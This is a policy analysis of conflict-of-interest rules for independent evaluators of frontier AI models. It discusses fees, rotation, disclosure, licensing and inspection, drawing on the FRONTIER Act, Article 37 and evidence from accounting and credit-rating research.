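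The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

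The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bipartisan bill that would create two levels of outside checking. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether they had followed their own safety framework. Those with at least $10 billion would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework was good enough. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still pending in September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and lists Illinois's SB 315 among the bill's targets.

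In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill because it would create a market for independent verification. But developers would still choose their verifiers, so licensed verifiers would have the usual reasons to please a client.

### Fees that depend on the result

An evaluator that earns more for passing a model has a reason to pass it. The House bill forbids developers to "condition any payment, or the amount of any payment, on the results" of a compliance audit, and Article 37 has a similar ban. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, never accepts payment that depends on its results. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and charges others nothing. Charging only the cost removes the profit from repeat contracts, but the cost includes salaries, so staff may still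 depend on those contracts.

Evidence that this ban has much effect by itself is hard to find. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the type of payment made no measurable difference.

By requiring a fixed fee, the ban also removes a less obvious temptation, which is to exaggerate flaws. Software companies, for example, often pay outside hackers a "bug bounty" for each flaw they report, and more for serious ones, which gives the hackers a reason to make a flaw sound serious. Drafters should be careful, though, not to ban bonuses for accuracy, such as the one in Gujarat.

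### Income from one client

The common accounting limit of 10% or 15% of fees from any one client would be hard for a specialist in frontier AI to meet. An evaluator paid equally by the accord's six signatories, and by no one else, would get 16.7% of its income from each. To reduce each share to 10%, it would have to earn 40% of its income elsewhere.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a higher threshold for AI and notes that evaluators could also stay below a cap by serving smaller AI companies or doing other kinds of work. That other work, particularly consulting, could create its own conflicts. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

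A cap on the share of a firm's income that comes from one client can also miss the people who depend most on that client. Enron provided about 0.6% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, so the firm would have easily met a 10% cap. Reynolds and Francis (2001) studied local offices of the five largest American accounting firms and found no sign that offices were more lenient with the clients they depended on most, and some sign that they were stricter. This is reassuring about large firms with reputations to protect, but it is weak evidence about an evaluator with 20 staff.

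### Consulting for audited clients

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling nine kinds of other services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. Under Article 37, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside AI companies. It rules out "other significant commercial business" with the developer but doesn't define "significant". The House bill bars an auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it isn't clear whether a consulting contract would count.

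Such a ban removes consulting income that a harsh report would put at risk, and it stops a firm that helped build a developer's controls from judging its own work.

The evidence from accounting is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of earnings manipulation at companies that bought a lot of non-audit services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between fees for these services and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling company might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found that companies that bought tax advice from their auditors later corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditors knew them better. So a ban on all non-audit services could make audits somewhat less accurate. The case is much stronger for banning audit firms from working on controls they will later audit.

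### Waiting periods and job offers

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a member of an audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for moves in either direction between auditors and developers. It recognises that long waiting periods could leave too few experts, and suggests letting people who recently worked for a developer do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

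AEF-1's checklist asks only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator could truthfully answer no after leaving the developer last month, or while holding a job offer from it. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks, but the checklist answer was still "No". By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous four years.

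Credit ratings provide good evidence on this conflict. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, they gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies did, but they didn't inflate their ratings of other companies. Kempf (2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than their colleagues, except on securities their future employers were selling.

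Hoping for a job in the industry can therefore encourage good work, as long as the analyst isn't judging the likely employer. A rule that evaluators must leave an assessment when job talks begin would deal with the worst cases, and would burden a small field much less than a one-year ban. But it wouldn't stop an evaluator from being lenient with a developer in the hope of starting such talks.

### Rotation

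Rotation limits how much future business an evaluator can lose by being honest. Suppose a client pays $1 million a year and can dismiss its evaluator at any time. If the evaluator can stay for ten years, an accurate report puts $9 million of later fees at risk in the first year and nothing in the last, for an average of $4.5 million. A three-year limit reduces that average to $1 million.

Article 37 lets an evaluator work for the same developer for ten consecutive years, so it does little to reduce this pressure in the early years. A shorter limit is more effective, but the developer keeps losing evaluators who have learned how its systems work. If three evaluators rotate among the same few developers, each will also expect to be hired again.

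*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotation mainly because evaluators may grow too familiar with a developer. In China, where individual audit partners must rotate, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. Partners may take more care when a colleague is about to see their work, and a newcomer may notice what they missed. In Italy, where companies must change the whole audit firm after nine years, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that a change brought extra costs and that audit quality was lower in the first three years afterward than later.

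For AI, this favours replacing the lead evaluator every few years while keeping the same organisation. But rotation offers weak protection if nobody checks the work. Gujarat's pollution auditors falsified their readings despite a three-year rotation limit.

### Disclosure

Nearly every proposal includes disclosure, because it takes little effort and forbids nothing. The House bill would require a compliance audit report to list the people involved, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed those conflicts. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, but Bak-Coleman argues that its specific questions are too narrow. For instance, an evaluator who had given his shares in the developer to his sister could answer them all truthfully without revealing it.

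Even full disclosure can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another volunteer who had studied the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Half of the advisers who gained from high guesses had that incentive disclosed to the guesser.

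| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the advice about $4 higher. Guessers discounted it more, but not by enough, so their guesses were less accurate than if they hadn't known about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned guessers, and also exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

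The advisers in the coin experiment couldn't escape their conflict, whereas an evaluator can refuse a fee or sell its shares. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it, and their advice improved. The coin experiment also had no professional standards, repeat customers or penalties. It is therefore better evidence against relying on disclosure alone than against disclosure itself.

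A customer who reads a line such as "the developer funded this assessment" still won't know how far to adjust the result. The disclosure is more useful to researchers, who could compare paid and unpaid reports if every evaluator disclosed its funding in the same way.

### Published scope

A statement of scope lets readers see what an evaluator left out. Under the House bill, a licensed verifier would have to describe what it examined, how it did so, and any material limits on its access. Article 37 requires auditors to explain why they couldn't audit something.

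SecureBio publishes which versions of a model it tested, with what settings and for how long, and says whether its access was too limited. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have "no authority" to remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction affects its conclusions.

Outsiders can't easily check whether an evaluator follows such rules, because contracts are usually secret. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* had to judge independence from signs visible in public documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contracts to make checking easier. It also recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the developer. A developer would then gain less by keeping its worst problem out of the audit's scope.

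Nobody seems to have tested whether scope rules make AI reports more accurate. Testing whether they make reports more open would be fairly easy. Nearly all the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored must have been written before AEF-1 existed. Scoring a similar set from 2026 would show whether evaluators that adopted the standard disclose more than they used to, and more than evaluators that didn't adopt it.

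### Licences and inspections

Licensing gives evaluators a reason to follow independence rules, because they could lose their licence for breaking them. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends professional bodies with public registers, peer review and the power to strike members off. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one organisation that would both accredit evaluators and fund them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for an AI equivalent of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which would write standards, certify auditors and inspect their work.

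Inspection has better evidence behind it than most independence rules. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those open to PCAOB inspection with those in countries whose governments kept inspectors out. Auditors who could face an inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. After Sarbanes-Oxley, over 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies, and DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that these firms had been worse on average than those that stayed.

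The fall in earnings manipulation suggests that many of these warnings were deserved, although more warnings don't always mean more accuracy, as credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act showed. The countries that kept inspectors out may also have differed in other ways.

Inspections work well only if firms don't know in advance what will be examined. In the mid-2010s, people who had moved from the PCAOB, which inspects US auditors, to the accounting firm KPMG helped it get confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Some of KPMG's staff then improved the paperwork for those audits, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI evaluators would need to make its own staff wait before taking jobs at the firms it inspects.

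The House bill would allow a limited kind of backcheck, in which the official in charge of licensing could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. But the bill doesn't require a random sample or a different verifier, and a verifier that repeats its own test is likely to repeat its mistakes.

The bill would also punish verifiers for missing problems more than for raising false alarms. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. It wouldn't lose its licence for recommending needless remedies. Since a miss would hurt verifiers far more than a false alarm, they would have reason to list every conceivable problem. The bill reduces this pressure by protecting them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, but a single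 miss could still put them out of business.

### Which way each rule pushes

Most independence rules come from a profession whose clients want good news, so they mainly restrain understatement.

| Rule | Effect on understatement | Effect on overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fee that depends on the result | Removes a reward for passing a model | Removes a reward for finding flaws |
| Cap on income from one client | Makes it easier to risk losing a client | Hardly any |
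| No consulting for audited clients | Removes income that a harsh report would put at risk | Helps if the ban covers repairs |
| Waiting period between jobs | Reduces the hope of a job with the developer | Helps if it covers jobs with the developer's rivals |
| Rotation | Reduces the future fees at stake | A successor may correct it |
| Disclosure | Helps readers who know how far to adjust | The same |
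| Published scope | Reveals what nobody tested | Reveals how many attempts a success took |
| Loss of licence for a missed danger | Discourages it | Encourages it |
| Repeat tests by someone else | Catches it | Catches it |

Rival developers can lead evaluators to overstate risk, and existing rules only partly address this. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid a rival from controlling an evaluator. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion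 but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

The most direct rule against overstating risk is to bar whoever reports a danger from selling the fix. Medicine provides some evidence. In the late 1990s Taiwan began to stop clinics from selling the drugs they prescribed, unless they employed a pharmacist. Chou, Yip and colleagues (2003) found that only the clinics without a pharmacist then prescribed drugs less often. An AI consultancy could use a similar loophole by moving its repair business into a sister company, so a ban should cover firms with the same owners. Under such a ban, clients would lose the savings from having one firm do both jobs.

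Publishing null results would show readers how many failed attempts lie behind a striking success. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends pre-registration, in which evaluators state their questions, measures and pass marks before they start. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. In 2000, researchers began to register trials and their main outcomes in advance. Of the trials published before then, 17 of 30 found a benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that fall.

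A public register of AI evaluations would also make it harder for developers to bury bad results, because outsiders could see which assessments never produced a report. Today even careful evaluators choose what to publish. SecureBio, for example, plans to release its own reports "when necessary and helpful". Red-teamers who attack public models without a contract wouldn't have to register, but conferences and customers could disregard unregistered results.

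A second evaluation helps most when a client can't judge the first one. In the earlier example, a warning from an assessor that sold the remedy raised the chance of a serious flaw only from 20% to 27%. Suppose an independent evaluator that detects 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models then examines the same model. The chance rises to 77% if it also finds the flaw and falls to 4% if it doesn't. These figures assume that the two evaluators make independent mistakes, so the second shouldn't see the first report before reaching a conclusion and shouldn't be able to bid for the repair.

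The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to use several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Developers would have to commission these extra evaluations routinely, because the mere possibility of a second opinion made little difference to the dentists in Zurich.
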